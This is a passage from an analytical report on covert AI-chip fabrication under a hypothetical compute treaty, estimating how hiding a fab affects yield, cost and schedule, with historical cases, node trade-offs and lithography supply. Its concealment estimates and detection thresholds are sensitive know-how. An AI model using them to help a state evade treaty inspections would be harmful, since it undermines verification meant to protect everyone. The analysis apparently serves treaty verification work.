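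CSIS's figures for phone chips provide another check. If the phone dies were the size of the Kirin 9020, a 70% phone-chip yield would imply an AI die yield of 18% in the Poisson model, close to the reported 20%. A 50% phone-chip yield would imply only 3%. With clustered defects (α = 2), the same phone-chip yields would imply 11–26% for the AI die, so CSIS's figures are more consistent with each other if defects cluster.

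It is also unclear how many AI dies SMIC had made when these reports appeared. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips. Counting finished Ascends is therefore a poor way to check SMIC's yield, and some of the reported figures may describe fairly small production runs.

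CSIS's 20% implies about 0.13 more defects per cm² than TSMC had in 2020. Most of that difference is already in the baseline for a hidden fab in China. For a country with full access to suppliers, the difference is a rough guide to what a hidden fab could lose by giving up that access, although some of it is due to SMIC's inexperience. Complete isolation might be worse, since CSIS's 2023 report describes foreign advisers who kept helping SMIC after the October 2022 controls, and South Korean firms that trained Chinese staff in maintenance and fab operations.

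SMIC's baseline yield is also likely to improve. Patel and colleagues blamed its poor yields on an immature process, export controls and large dies, and thought SMIC would very likely beat their forecasts as the process matured.

### Quiet rock, spare cores and smaller dies

The loss could be smaller for several reasons. Underground sites can vibrate less than surface ones, which is partly why Japanese physicists built the KAGRA gravitational-wave detector inside a mountain. If the state isolates the fans and pumps well, vibration should not lower an underground fab's yield. It would not raise the yield much either, because an open fab's floor already meets its tools' requirements.

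Spare cores make a bigger difference. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing core, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still use the die. Suppose that cores cover 75% of a 6.65 cm² die and that the chip can run with two of its 32 cores switched off. With 0.24 defects per cm², there are on average 1.2 defects in the cores and 0.4 elsewhere. The die is usable if the rest of it is clean and the cores have no more than two defects:

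Usable share = exp(−0.4) × exp(−1.2) × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² ÷ 2) = 59%

Only 20% of the open fab's dies would be perfect, but dies with one or two faulty cores would still be usable, with at most 6% less computing capacity. If hiding the fab added 0.10 defects per cm², the usable share would fall to 43%. The hidden fab would then keep 73% of the open fab's output, compared with 51% if only perfect dies were usable.

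CSIS reports low demand for degraded Huawei chips, but a state secretly stockpiling computing capacity would have no customers to satisfy. Not every faulty die can be rescued, because a fault in the shared memory or the external connections can ruin it. Some reported yields may already include rescued dies, in which case this correction would count them twice.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 4 cm² each, while the 910C has two of about 6.65 cm², and thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. At 0.24 defects per cm², the smaller die raises yield from 20% to 38%, so each wafer provides almost twice as much working silicon. If concealment added 0.10 defects per cm², the smaller die would keep 67% of its open-fab yield and the larger one 51%. But the designer needs more of the smaller dies for the same computing capacity and has to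 connect them, which moves some of the risk to packaging.

### Losses in packaging

About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources. Epoch AI assumes 80% in its own calculations. A 910C has two processor dies and, if each memory stack holds 16 GB, eight stacks to provide its 128 GB. If each of those ten parts has the same chance of going in correctly, a 75% packaging yield means a success rate of about 97.2% per part:

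0.972^10 = 0.75

If a hidden packaging line had a yield of only 96% per part, its packaging yield would be 66%. Using four small dies instead of two large ones would add two parts to every package, and the packaging yield would be 71% at 97.2% per part.

These failures are expensive because they can also destroy good dies and scarce memory. At a 75% packaging yield, each working 910C uses up nearly 11 memory stacks, compared with 12 at 66%. If memory is the scarcest input, as Patel and colleagues expected for Huawei, a few percentage points of packaging yield could matter more to a violator than the same number of points of fab yield.

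Stacking processor dies would be even harder. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, both layers would be good in about half of two-layer stacks of small phone dies, but in only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 8 cm² dies.

### Estimates for each form of concealment

The next table adds up the likely sources of extra defects for a hidden fab in a state already under export controls. Slower learning adds 0.02–0.06 defects per cm², and losing whatever outside help the state's open fabs still receive adds 0.01–0.03. A purpose-built site adds up to 0.01, and a converted building up to 0.03. Running two complete sites adds a further 0.02–0.04 because each learns from fewer wafers, while splitting one line between sites adds 0.10 if wafers make twenty trips between them. These figures are all assumptions. The examples above and SMIC's gap with TSMC suggest their rough size, but nobody has measured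 them in a hidden fab.

| Form of concealment | Added defects per cm² | Share of open-fab yield kept, 6.65 cm² die | Same, 4 cm² die | Same, 1 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | 0.03–0.10 | 51–82% | 67–89% | 90–97% |
| Cover facility | 0.03–0.12 | 45–82% | 62–89% | 89–97% |
| Two complete sites | 0.05–0.14 | 39–72% | 57–82% | 87–95% |
| One line split between sites, 20 trips | 0.13–0.20 | 26–42% | 45–59% | 82–88% |

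For a state with full access to suppliers, the analyst should add as much as 0.13 to each range, because the state would also have to give up that access to hide the fab.

The choice of yield model matters about as much as any of the physical assumptions. At the high end of the underground range, a hidden fab making 6.65 cm² dies keeps 51% of an open fab's yield in the Poisson model. If defects cluster with α = 2, and the open fab again starts from a 20% yield, the hidden fab keeps 76%. An analyst with maps of the failed dies on real wafers could estimate α directly. Without those maps, running both models is sensible.

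CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of the 910B dies. At a 20% yield, an open Chinese fab gets 16 good dies from each wafer, enough for eight 910Cs, of which six survive packaging. An underground fab with the smallest yield loss in the table and normal packaging would get about five working 910Cs per wafer. With the largest yield loss, 5% of wafers ruined by power dips, and a 66% packaging yield, it would get between two and three, and would need more than twice as many wafers to match the open fab's output.

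## Checking the estimates against factories that were hidden or dispersed

Three past programmes can be used to check whether these estimates are plausible, though not to confirm them: Germany's dispersed and underground aircraft plants, Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, and Iraq's undeclared enrichment sites. The programmes are consistent with a cost increase of tens of per cent and a delay of a few months to a few years, but they offer almost no evidence on yield. Most of the figures also combine the effects of hiding with those of war, sanctions or bad management.

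### Germany's aircraft factories, 1943–1945

Germany scattered its aircraft industry to escape Allied bombing. Some firms moved early, but the general order came only in February 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which draws on captured records and interviews with German managers, describes a plan to break up 27 main airframe plants into 729 small ones. About 300 of these were in use by the end of the war. Gilbert, who worked on the same study, counts 329 in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946).

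Germany made 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and the Survey estimated that it could have made about 18,000 more. The Survey attributed roughly half of this shortfall to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal therefore reduced output by about 9,000 aircraft, or 13% of the 71,000 that Germany could have made. The percentage was probably higher after February 1944, when most of the dispersal happened. The Survey measured the shortfall against official production plans, which it thought realistic overall, but it called the plans of late 1944 "fantasy" programmes.

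German aircraft plants could also absorb disruption unusually easily, because they had about twice the capacity they needed and mostly ran a single shift. Firms could add shifts and build up stocks of parts before they moved. Monthly output doubled between February and July 1944, while the dispersal was under way, largely because of orders placed the year before. A fab normally runs day and night, so it has no idle shifts to make up for a disruption.

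Dr Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee for aircraft, estimated that dispersal also required 20% more workers, including people to move materials, inspect parts and chase deliveries. He said that indirect workers, who support production without doing it themselves, rose from just over 40% of the workforce to just over 50%. These figures are consistent, because adding 20 indirect workers to a plant with 60 direct and 40 indirect workers makes half of its 120 workers indirect. The Survey's table for October 1944 gives an indirect share of 57%, which would imply an increase of up to 39% in the workforce, though dispersal may not account for all of it.

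Messerschmitt, one of the main aircraft makers, gave the Survey a comparison of two hidden plants, one in a forest and one underground.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production floor, planned | 5,600 m² | 4,200 m² |
| Production floor, finished | 5,600 m² | 2,500 m² |
| Other floor space, planned | 9,300 m² | 3,900 m² |
| Other floor space, finished | 9,300 m² | None |
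| Construction time, planned | 2 months | 8 months |
| Construction time, actual | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 0.7 million Reichsmarks | 4.1 million Reichsmarks |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

The underground plant cost 8 times as much per square metre of production floor as the forest one based on the planned area, and 13 times as much based on the area finished. The forest factory was a group of wooden sheds, so these ratios probably overstate how much more an underground plant cost than an ordinary factory. If we assume an ordinary factory cost three to five times as much as a shed, the multiplier would be 1.6–4.3, compared with the 1.3–3 estimated earlier for an underground fab building. The cost figures may be too low, because about half of the airframe workforce were foreigners, prisoners of war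 and Jews, many of them forced to work.

Digging can take much longer than planned, as it did at Kematen. After 10 months the builders had finished 60% of the production floor. At that pace the whole floor would have taken almost 17 months, twice the planned time. If the 18 months of digging assumed earlier for an underground fab also doubled, the fab would take 78 months to reach first output instead of 60.

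Moving an existing line was quicker than this, but still disruptive. Junkers, which made aircraft and engines, spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal and said that moving its engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set output back three months. BMW decided in March 1944 to move engine production from Munich into a railway tunnel in Alsace. It completed the move in September, just as the Allied advance forced it to leave. The Survey concluded that BMW lost more engines through the move than through earlier bombing.

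Conditions underground varied widely. Gilbert describes the purpose-built Nordhausen tunnels, which had about 93,000 m² of working space, as reasonably satisfactory. Daimler-Benz moved the machine shop of its main engine plant to a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp harmed the machine tools and the local power supply often failed. The Survey reports that after a raid in July 1944, output of the plant's main engine recovered to only 70% of its earlier rate. The plant's total engine output averaged only about 600 a month from September to December, compared with 1,200 before the raid.

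Some of that loss came from bomb damage to power lines and railways, which a peacetime fab would not suffer. The damp is more relevant because it came from the site and the ventilation. Daimler-Benz's managers concluded that an underground plant could not work properly under air attack without its own power, water, foundry and assembly line.

Quality fell less than quantity. The Survey found no conclusive evidence that production problems had reduced aircraft performance by more than 5–10%, even though firms were short of inspectors and parts from different sites did not always fit together. However, a small fault can ruin an entire chip, whereas it might only make a fighter slightly slower.

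The forest factories also show that hiding can cost little when the searchers have only aerial photographs. Allied intelligence never found the exact location of any of these factories. Germany moved production underground mainly to protect it from bombs, so much of the extra cost at Kematen paid for protection rather than concealment. Inspectors who can follow tool sales, question staff and demand access would be harder to evade than aerial photography, and the German record has no figure for that kind of concealment.

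### Fordow and Natanz

Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran does this with centrifuges linked in groups called cascades. Its main plant, at Natanz, has enriched uranium since February 2007. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it was building a second plant. That plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near Qom.

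The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that inspectors at Fordow in October 2009 found construction well advanced but no centrifuges. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. Natanz had about 8,700 installed by early November, and MEMRI, a media-monitoring group, gives a planned total of 50,000. Fordow would therefore have been about a third of the size of Natanz at the time, and 6% of Natanz's planned size.

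Iran said work on Fordow began in the second half of 2007, but *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) places the start between January 2006 and June 2007. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so on Brannan's dates the project would have taken three and a half to six years. On the same dates, Iran sent its letter to the IAEA 27 to 44 months after work began.

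Natanz is a poor baseline for Fordow's schedule. It was an undeclared site until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in August 2002, and Iran then suspended enrichment for more than two years during negotiations. The four and a half years between its exposure and its first enrichment include that pause but leave out the earlier building work. Fordow may also have had a head start. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) thought Iran might have used an existing military tunnel, and Iran described the site as one of several it had already prepared for emergencies. The case therefore cannot show whether hiding slowed construction.

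Iran told the IAEA that Natanz was under threat of attack and that the small plant at Fordow would allow enrichment to continue if Natanz were hit. The threat was real. *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* describes how the United States bombed Fordow itself in June 2025. But the need for protection explains why Iran built the plant under a mountain better than it explains why Iran kept the plant secret, because a declared plant would have had just as much rock above it.

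The plant's purpose could also explain its size. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* calculates that 3,000 centrifuges could make 12–14 kg of weapons-grade uranium in their first year, almost enough for one crude bomb. It assumes that each machine produces 0.6–0.7 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), assumes 0.44, which would give about 9 kg. FAS thought the plant was a bad size for either a commercial or a military programme and suggested that it might be one of several.

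Concealment may have limited the size too, since a bigger plant would have needed more tunnels, power and deliveries. But a state that wanted one bomb's worth of uranium a year would have had little use for 50,000 centrifuges, so the plant's purpose could explain most of the difference. For that reason, 6% of an open plant's size may not be the most that a state can hide.

Fordow also provides no figure for lost output, because Iran had to declare the plant before any centrifuges were installed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the centrifuges at Natanz, the open plant, produced four to five times less than the most widely cited values. If Fordow had run in secret with the same machines, anyone comparing its output with those values would have attributed to hiding a shortfall that both plants shared.

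The hidden plant depended on the open one at Natanz, which provided some of its equipment and was also going to assemble centrifuges and clean equipment for it. That fits the earlier suggestion that a hidden fab would lose less yield if it could copy an open one.

### Iraq's enrichment plants

Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Albright, who took part in the later inspections, puts the cost of pursuing at least five enrichment methods at more than $1 billion in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). The main one used magnets to bend beams of uranium ions, so that the lighter isotope landed in a separate collector. Iraq planned to install 90 separators, the machines that did this, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and to build a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of the capital.

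In April 1987, Iraq signed a contract of about $110 million with a Yugoslav firm for the buildings of its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. It set aside another $55 million for chemical buildings and a power station. The main construction was to take 37 months. Iraq planned to install 24 of the 70 large separators by December 1990 but had installed only eight when Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. In their best month, those eight produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, around 5% of what Albright calculates they should have made.

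Iraq hoped to have its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium by about January 1993. Albright thought mid-1993 was the earliest realistic date unless Iraq obtained partly enriched uranium to start from, and that problems would probably add at least another year or two. On those estimates, the delay would have been at least 18–30 months, or 26–43% of the planned length of just under six years.

The plan was for a secret plant, so it already allowed for whatever time Iraq expected secrecy to take. The delay measures how far the project fell behind that plan, not how much time concealment added. Albright traces much of it to unreliable ion sources and badly made vacuum parts. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* also describes a supply problem. Iraq had a foundry built in 1988 but could not make suitable iron for the magnets until June 1990, and meanwhile ordered parts from Europe.

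Management problems also contributed. The leaders of two enrichment teams fell out, and in 1987 one team moved to a separate organisation. Sanctions explain little of the early delay, because Tarmiya was already about a year behind when the United Nations imposed its embargo in August 1990. The war then ended the programme before anyone could see whether the separators would improve.

Iraqi contractors reused the plans for the Tarmiya plant to build Ash Sharqat. They worked without foreign help, which made the project easier to keep secret. They began after a decision in late 1987 and had finished 80–90% of the construction by January 1991. At that pace, they would have needed 41–49 months in total. The Yugoslav contract for Tarmiya's main buildings specified 37 months, but work at Tarmiya ran late, and its chemical buildings were still unfinished after 45 months. Excluding foreign builders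 therefore seems to have added months rather than years, at least for an above-ground plant with a copied design.

Staffing two sites was harder. Iraq first planned to equip them in alternating stages, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other. In 1990 it decided to finish Tarmiya first. Iraqi officials told inspectors that Ash Sharqat lacked housing and that they could not train enough people for both plants at once. The earlier estimate for two fab sites assumed there were enough engineers to qualify both at once, and added seven months if one team had to qualify them one after the other. Iraq's experience makes the slower schedule more plausible for a state with few specialists.

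Some of the hiding was cheap. Iraq buried the power lines to Tarmiya and told inspectors that the plant made transformers, a claim that FAS calls implausible. Inspections at the time were also weak. Baker explains that they concentrated on declared sites, and that governments strengthened them because Iraq had nearly succeeded. A state facing challenge inspections and controls on tool sales would have to spend more on concealment than Iraq did.

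*Nuclear*, a report from the later American-led Iraq Survey Group, says that the 1991 bombing campaign hit Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, but that nobody had found the centrifuge research site at Rashdiya or the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat. Large plants are easier to find, so they are overrepresented in the record of failed concealment.

### How a fab differs

An aircraft factory can rework a part that does not fit, and Iraq's separators ran independently, so the rest could carry on when one broke down. In a fab, a fault at any step can ruin a die for good. If each of 500 steps ruins one die in a thousand, 61% of dies survive (0.999^500), but if each ruins two in a thousand, only 37% do. A small lapse that a wartime aircraft inspector might have let through could therefore cut a fab's output of working dies by almost 40% if it recurred at every step.

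These factories also got their equipment differently than a hidden fab would. German firms moved machines they already owned, and bombing had destroyed only about 5% of the engine industry's machine tools by September 1944. Iraq chose its main enrichment method partly because export controls did not cover the main equipment. Neither case shows what happens when a factory needs hundreds of tools from a few foreign manufacturers and cannot call their engineers for help. Iraq's trouble with magnet iron is the closest parallel, but it involved only one fairly simple material.

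Chipmaking also depends more on continued learning than aircraft production did. Most German aircraft built in 1944 were models that the workforce had been building for years. When Messerschmitt put a new jet, the Me 262, into production at dispersed and underground sites, the Survey judged that an established plant would have saved time and made design problems easier to solve. It also found that design changes became almost impossible to make efficiently once many sites had to adopt them. A new fab faces both problems because its engineers have to keep changing the process until the yield rises. These findings support the assumption that dispersed and isolated teams learn more slowly, but do not show how much more slowly.

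### The range the cases support

The table compares the earlier estimates with the closest historical figures. Most of the historical figures are better treated as rough upper limits on the effect of hiding than as central estimates, because they also include the effects of other factors.

| Quantity | Estimate for a hidden fab | Nearest historical figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an underground building, relative to an ordinary one | 1.3–3 times | 1.6–4.3 times (Kematen) | Assumes that a normal factory cost 3–5 times as much as a wooden shed |
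| Extra cost of dispersal | 15–32% for two sites, 38–90% for five | 20–39% more workers (Germany) | Compares capital with labour |
| Extra time to prepare an underground site | 12 months | About 9 months beyond its own plan (Kematen, projected) | The plan was already for an underground plant |
| Extra time to put up buildings without foreign contractors | No separate estimate | 4–12 months against the contract schedule (Ash Sharqat) | Tarmiya was also late |
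| Output lost to dispersal | 28–61% of working large dies, for two sites | 13% of aircraft (Germany) | Spare capacity hid some of the loss |
| Output lost by going underground | 18–49% of working large dies | 30–50% of engines (Daimler-Benz) | Includes bomb damage and power cuts |

The last two rows compare different kinds of loss. Daimler-Benz lost engine production because machines stood idle or deliveries failed, while the yield estimate counts only faulty chips. The similar percentages for underground plants therefore do not confirm the yield estimate, and a hidden fab could suffer both kinds of loss.

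The cost ranges are the best supported of the estimates, and they give no reason to expect hiding to make a whole fab several times more expensive. The evidence on delay is weaker. It is consistent with the earlier estimate of about two extra years, but also with a much shorter delay if the state already had a site and trained staff.

None of the three cases provides the price of a chip tool bought in secret, the time needed to qualify a process without the toolmakers' help, or the number of defects that concealment adds to a wafer. Those figures would have to come from chipmaking itself, and until they do, the analyst should keep them marked as assumptions.

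## Choosing between an older node and a smaller output

The estimates so far assume a 7 nm fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month. A state could instead use an older process, which is easier to run, or build a smaller 7 nm fab. With one plausible pair of yields for the two processes, a 12 nm wafer provides almost as much computing capacity as a 7 nm wafer. The choice therefore depends largely on whether lithography machines, memory or electricity is hardest to get.

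### How to model the choice

An analyst should assume that the state wants as much computing capacity as its tools, cleanroom space, memory and power allow. For each node, the scarcest of these sets the total:

Achievable capacity = smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount of that input needed per H100e)

The state would prefer the node with the larger result. The risk of exposure caps the supplies it can use. For example, if the state thinks it can hide only 100 MW of data centres, its power supply is 100 MW, even if the national grid could provide more.

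For cleanroom space, the amount needed depends on what each wafer yields:

H100e per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × H100e per die

### Computing capacity per wafer

Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's V100, which TSMC made on a 12 nm process from 2017, are convenient examples because both are large AI chips close to the limit of what their process could make. The 910B die measures 665 mm² and the V100 die 815 mm². A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d:

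Dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, A, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 80 dies for the 910B (106.3 − 25.8), which matches CSIS's estimate, and 63 for the V100 (86.7 − 23.3).

The 910B is usually rated at about 320 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 0.32 H100e. Tests of the two-die 910C support this. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, or 0.30 H100e per die. Nvidia rated the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second, or 0.126 H100e.

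If 20% of the 7 nm dies work, as CSIS's sources reported for SMIC, and 60% of the 12 nm dies do, which is an assumption, the results are almost the same:

7 nm: 80 × 0.20 × 0.32 = 5.1 H100e per wafer

12 nm: 63 × 0.60 × 0.126 = 4.8 H100e per wafer

If every die worked, a 7 nm wafer would provide 25.6 H100e and a 12 nm wafer would provide 7.9. The 7 nm wafer therefore provides more as long as its yield is above 31% of the 12 nm wafer's yield.

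| 12 nm yield | H100e per 12 nm wafer | 7 nm yield needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 | 12% |
| 60% | 4.8 | 19% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 25% |

SMIC's reported yields for AI dies range from 20% to 50%, so most of these yields favour 7 nm. SemiAnalysis once relayed a claim from its Chinese sources that SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per cm². In the Poisson model, that defect density would give a 7 nm yield of 39% and about 10 H100e per wafer.

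The tie may also come from counting yield in two different ways. Nvidia sold the V100 with 80 of its 84 processing blocks switched on, so a die with a few faulty blocks was still usable. If the blocks cover 75% of the die, about 60% of V100 dies would be usable even at 0.24 defects per cm², the density that a 20% yield implies for the 910B. If any defect made a die unusable, a 60% yield would require a density of 0.06 defects per cm², slightly lower than the density SemiAnalysis gives for TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes. A sanctioned state is unlikely to achieve that density even on an old process.

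If the V100 gets this allowance, the 910B should too. In the earlier example, two spare cores raised the share of usable 910B dies from 20% to 59% at the same defect density. A 7 nm wafer would then provide 14–15 H100e, about three times as much as a 12 nm wafer. But if SMIC's reported 20% already includes dies with cores switched off, the two nodes remain tied. An analyst should find out whether it does before refining anything else in this comparison.

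Smaller dies also favour the newer node. Suppose the designer uses 4 cm² dies at both nodes, computing capacity shrinks in proportion to die area, and all faulty dies are discarded. With 0.24 defects per cm² at 7 nm and 0.06 at 12 nm, the 7 nm wafer provides 10.5 H100e and the 12 nm wafer 6.9. The older process gains less from smaller dies because more of its larger dies already worked.

Hiding the fab could favor either node. If it added 0.10 defects per cm² at both, the 7 nm wafer would provide 2.6 H100e and the 12 nm wafer 2.1, because the V100 die is larger. However, circuits with larger features can still work despite some particles that would ruin finer ones. If hiding the fab added only half as many defects at 12 nm, the 12 nm wafer would provide 3.2 H100e, more than the 7 nm wafer.

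### What an older process saves

A 12 nm process has fewer steps than a 7 nm one, so each wafer needs fewer tools and less floor space. Capital costs give a rough idea of the difference. The earlier estimates were $250 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts at 7 nm and $156 million at the first Kumamoto fab, a ratio of 1.6. If floor space follows the same ratio, a cleanroom with space for 5,000 wafer starts a month at 12 nm would fit only about 3,100 at 7 nm. The 7 nm yield would then have to reach 30%, rather than 19%, to match a 12 nm yield of 60%. The ratio probably overstates the difference, because much of the Kumamoto fab's capacity is for still older and cheaper processes.

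The saving in lithography is probably larger. The earlier cost estimate was based on an assumption that each 7 nm wafer needs 35 passes through an advanced DUV machine. If a 12 nm wafer needs 15, which is also an assumption, each H100e takes 6.8 passes at 7 nm with a 20% yield and 3.1 at 12 nm with a 60% yield. A state with few lithography machines but plenty of everything else could therefore make about twice as much computing capacity at the older node.

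Older processes are also more common. Many ordinary fabs run at 12–28 nm, and a violator could recruit their staff, use one as a cover facility, or run AI wafers on part of a declared line. A treaty that monitored only the most advanced fabs would miss this production, and inspecting every fab capable of 12 nm would require far more inspectors.

### Which lithography machines a state could get

A fab that moved to 12 nm would still need immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the maker of China's new machines as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that absorbed teams from two earlier lithography firms. The company reportedly planned to raise output from about five machines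 in 2026 to 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

These machines are for testing on production lines rather than for volume output, and they still depend on foreign suppliers. James reports that many critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries held back production in 2026. The design prints 28 nm-class features in a single exposure and can reportedly reach 7 nm by repeating exposures. Repeated exposures require a fast machine that aligns each layer accurately with the next, but nobody has published this machine's speed or alignment accuracy.

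The Chinese machines are assumed here to run at 25,000 passes a month, a quarter of the speed assumed earlier for foreign ones. A fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month would then need seven machines at 7 nm but only three at 12 nm, not counting spares. At the 2026 rate, seven machines would take more than a year's output, and three would take about seven months' worth.

Another Chinese firm, SMEE, says it sources more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking lithography machines domestically, and that the machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). But according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, SMEE's only sustained sales have been of machines that use an older kind of light than DUV, and its 28 nm machine seems to exist mostly in statements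 and rumours. Even a fully domestic machine would need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers, and Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the country's photoresist for DUV machines.

Forecasts of when China will catch up differ by several years:

- The investment bank UBS expects high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years, as TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports.
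- The AI Futures Project puts large-scale commercial use of 7 nm-capable Chinese machines in the mid-2030s.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of milestone, since a factory can build many machines before any of them makes 7 nm chips reliably. The AI Futures Project matches the best Chinese prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML then took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took three more to begin commercial 7 nm production. Adding 8–11 years to 2025 gives 2033–2036. This is a rough guide because it relies on only one company's history. The project also lists several reasons why China could move faster, including espionage, state funding and the use of AI in research.

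Both forecasts are about commercial production, which a hidden fab does not need. JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times argued that a handful of machines is very different from tools that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. That is a good reason to doubt that Aishengna threatens ASML's business. But a violator might accept slow machines that break down often if it needed only three or four and had no customers to lose. The commercial dates are therefore too late to use as the earliest date for a hidden fab.

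Foreign machines already in the country are a more immediate source. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Patel and colleagues note that the NXT:1980, a widely exported ASML model, is capable of 7 nm-class production. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes access to older lithography equipment as a bigger threat than China's prototype EUV machine.

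The hidden 7 nm fab in the earlier estimates needs three such machines, including a spare, which is less than 2% of those 180 imports. Not all of the imported machines can make 7 nm chips, and a missing one would leave a gap in an open fab. Still, a treaty agency would probably learn more from a complete inventory of imported machines than from tracking progress on domestic ones. Lithography is a weak reason to choose an older node for a state that already has these machines and a working 7 nm process, as China does. A state that had to rely entirely on new domestic machines might have to use 12 or 28 nm.

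A hidden fab without foreign EUV machines has little prospect of reaching nodes well beyond 7 nm. CNAS expects the Shenzhen prototype to enter commercial use in 2030 at the earliest, the AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines to be in large-scale use in the late 2030s, and UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop them within a decade. Some Chinese firms are trying to do without EUV. The start-up Yuanjiwei opened a pilot line in July 2026 for chips made from two-dimensional materials, and hopes to reach the equivalent of 5 nm by 2029 (Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). A pilot line is a long way from a fab that can make large AI dies, so an analyst can reasonably leave this route out of a central estimate.

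China's tool industry is weakest in lithography, but it is also weak in measuring tools. According to James, domestic suppliers met more than 40% of Chinese fabs' demand for etching and deposition tools in 2025, 25% for measuring tools and 18% for lithography tools. An older node would need fewer etching and deposition steps, but China depends least on imports for the tools used in those steps. It would also work with less precise measuring tools, and that may matter more to a fab that has to find its own defects.

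### Power for the finished chips

An older node makes manufacturing easier but the data centre harder to hide, because the chips use more power per H100e. The V100's maximum power is 300 W, or 2.4 kW per H100e. The 910B's is usually given as about 400 W, or 1.25 kW per H100e, while the H100 itself uses 0.7 kW.

A data centre also needs power for cooling, networking and other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10 MW facility with about 10,000 H100e, or 1 kW for each H100. That is 1.43 times the chip's own power. With the same overhead, the 7 nm chips would need 1.8 kW per H100e and the 12 nm chips 3.4 kW.

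Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. The next table shows what 100,000 H100e would require at each node.

| Chip | Total power | Number of 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100 MW | 10 |
| 7 nm, 910B | 179 MW | 18 |
| 12 nm, V100 | 340 MW | 34 |

The data centres would soon use more power than the fab. At the 2–4 MW per 1,000 monthly wafer starts assumed earlier, a fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month uses 10–20 MW. Before packaging losses, the chips it makes each month would need another 46 MW of data centre power at 7 nm, or 81 MW at 12 nm. A state that chose the older node to make its fab less conspicuous would therefore have to hide about 75% more data centre power for each month's chips.

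The power penalty matters much less if the state stores the chips and turns them on only after openly leaving the treaty. Stored chips use no power, and by then the state could run them in data centres it had previously declared. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the violator means to train AI systems in secret, in which case the penalty counts fully, or only to build up a stockpile, in which case it hardly counts. Even with a stockpile, the state would still need enough electricity and cooling when it turned the chips on.

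The treaty's limits also affect the choice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, because the fab can then be smaller and simpler. They think even this fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose track of hidden data centres first. Their argument assumes the fab and the data centre shrink together. An older node weakens it somewhat, because it makes the fab simpler but the data centre bigger.

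### A smaller 7 nm line

The alternative is to keep the 7 nm process and accept fewer wafers. A line with 2,000 wafer starts a month would make about 10,000 H100e a month before packaging losses, or 120,000 a year. It would need roughly 4–8 MW of power and 70,000 lithography passes a month, which one foreign DUV machine could provide.

Halving a fab's size cuts its cost, and the number of people who know about it, by less than half. If cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6–0.8, as assumed earlier, a fab half the size costs 57–66% as much. The number of specialist engineers falls even less, and yield improves more slowly on a small line.

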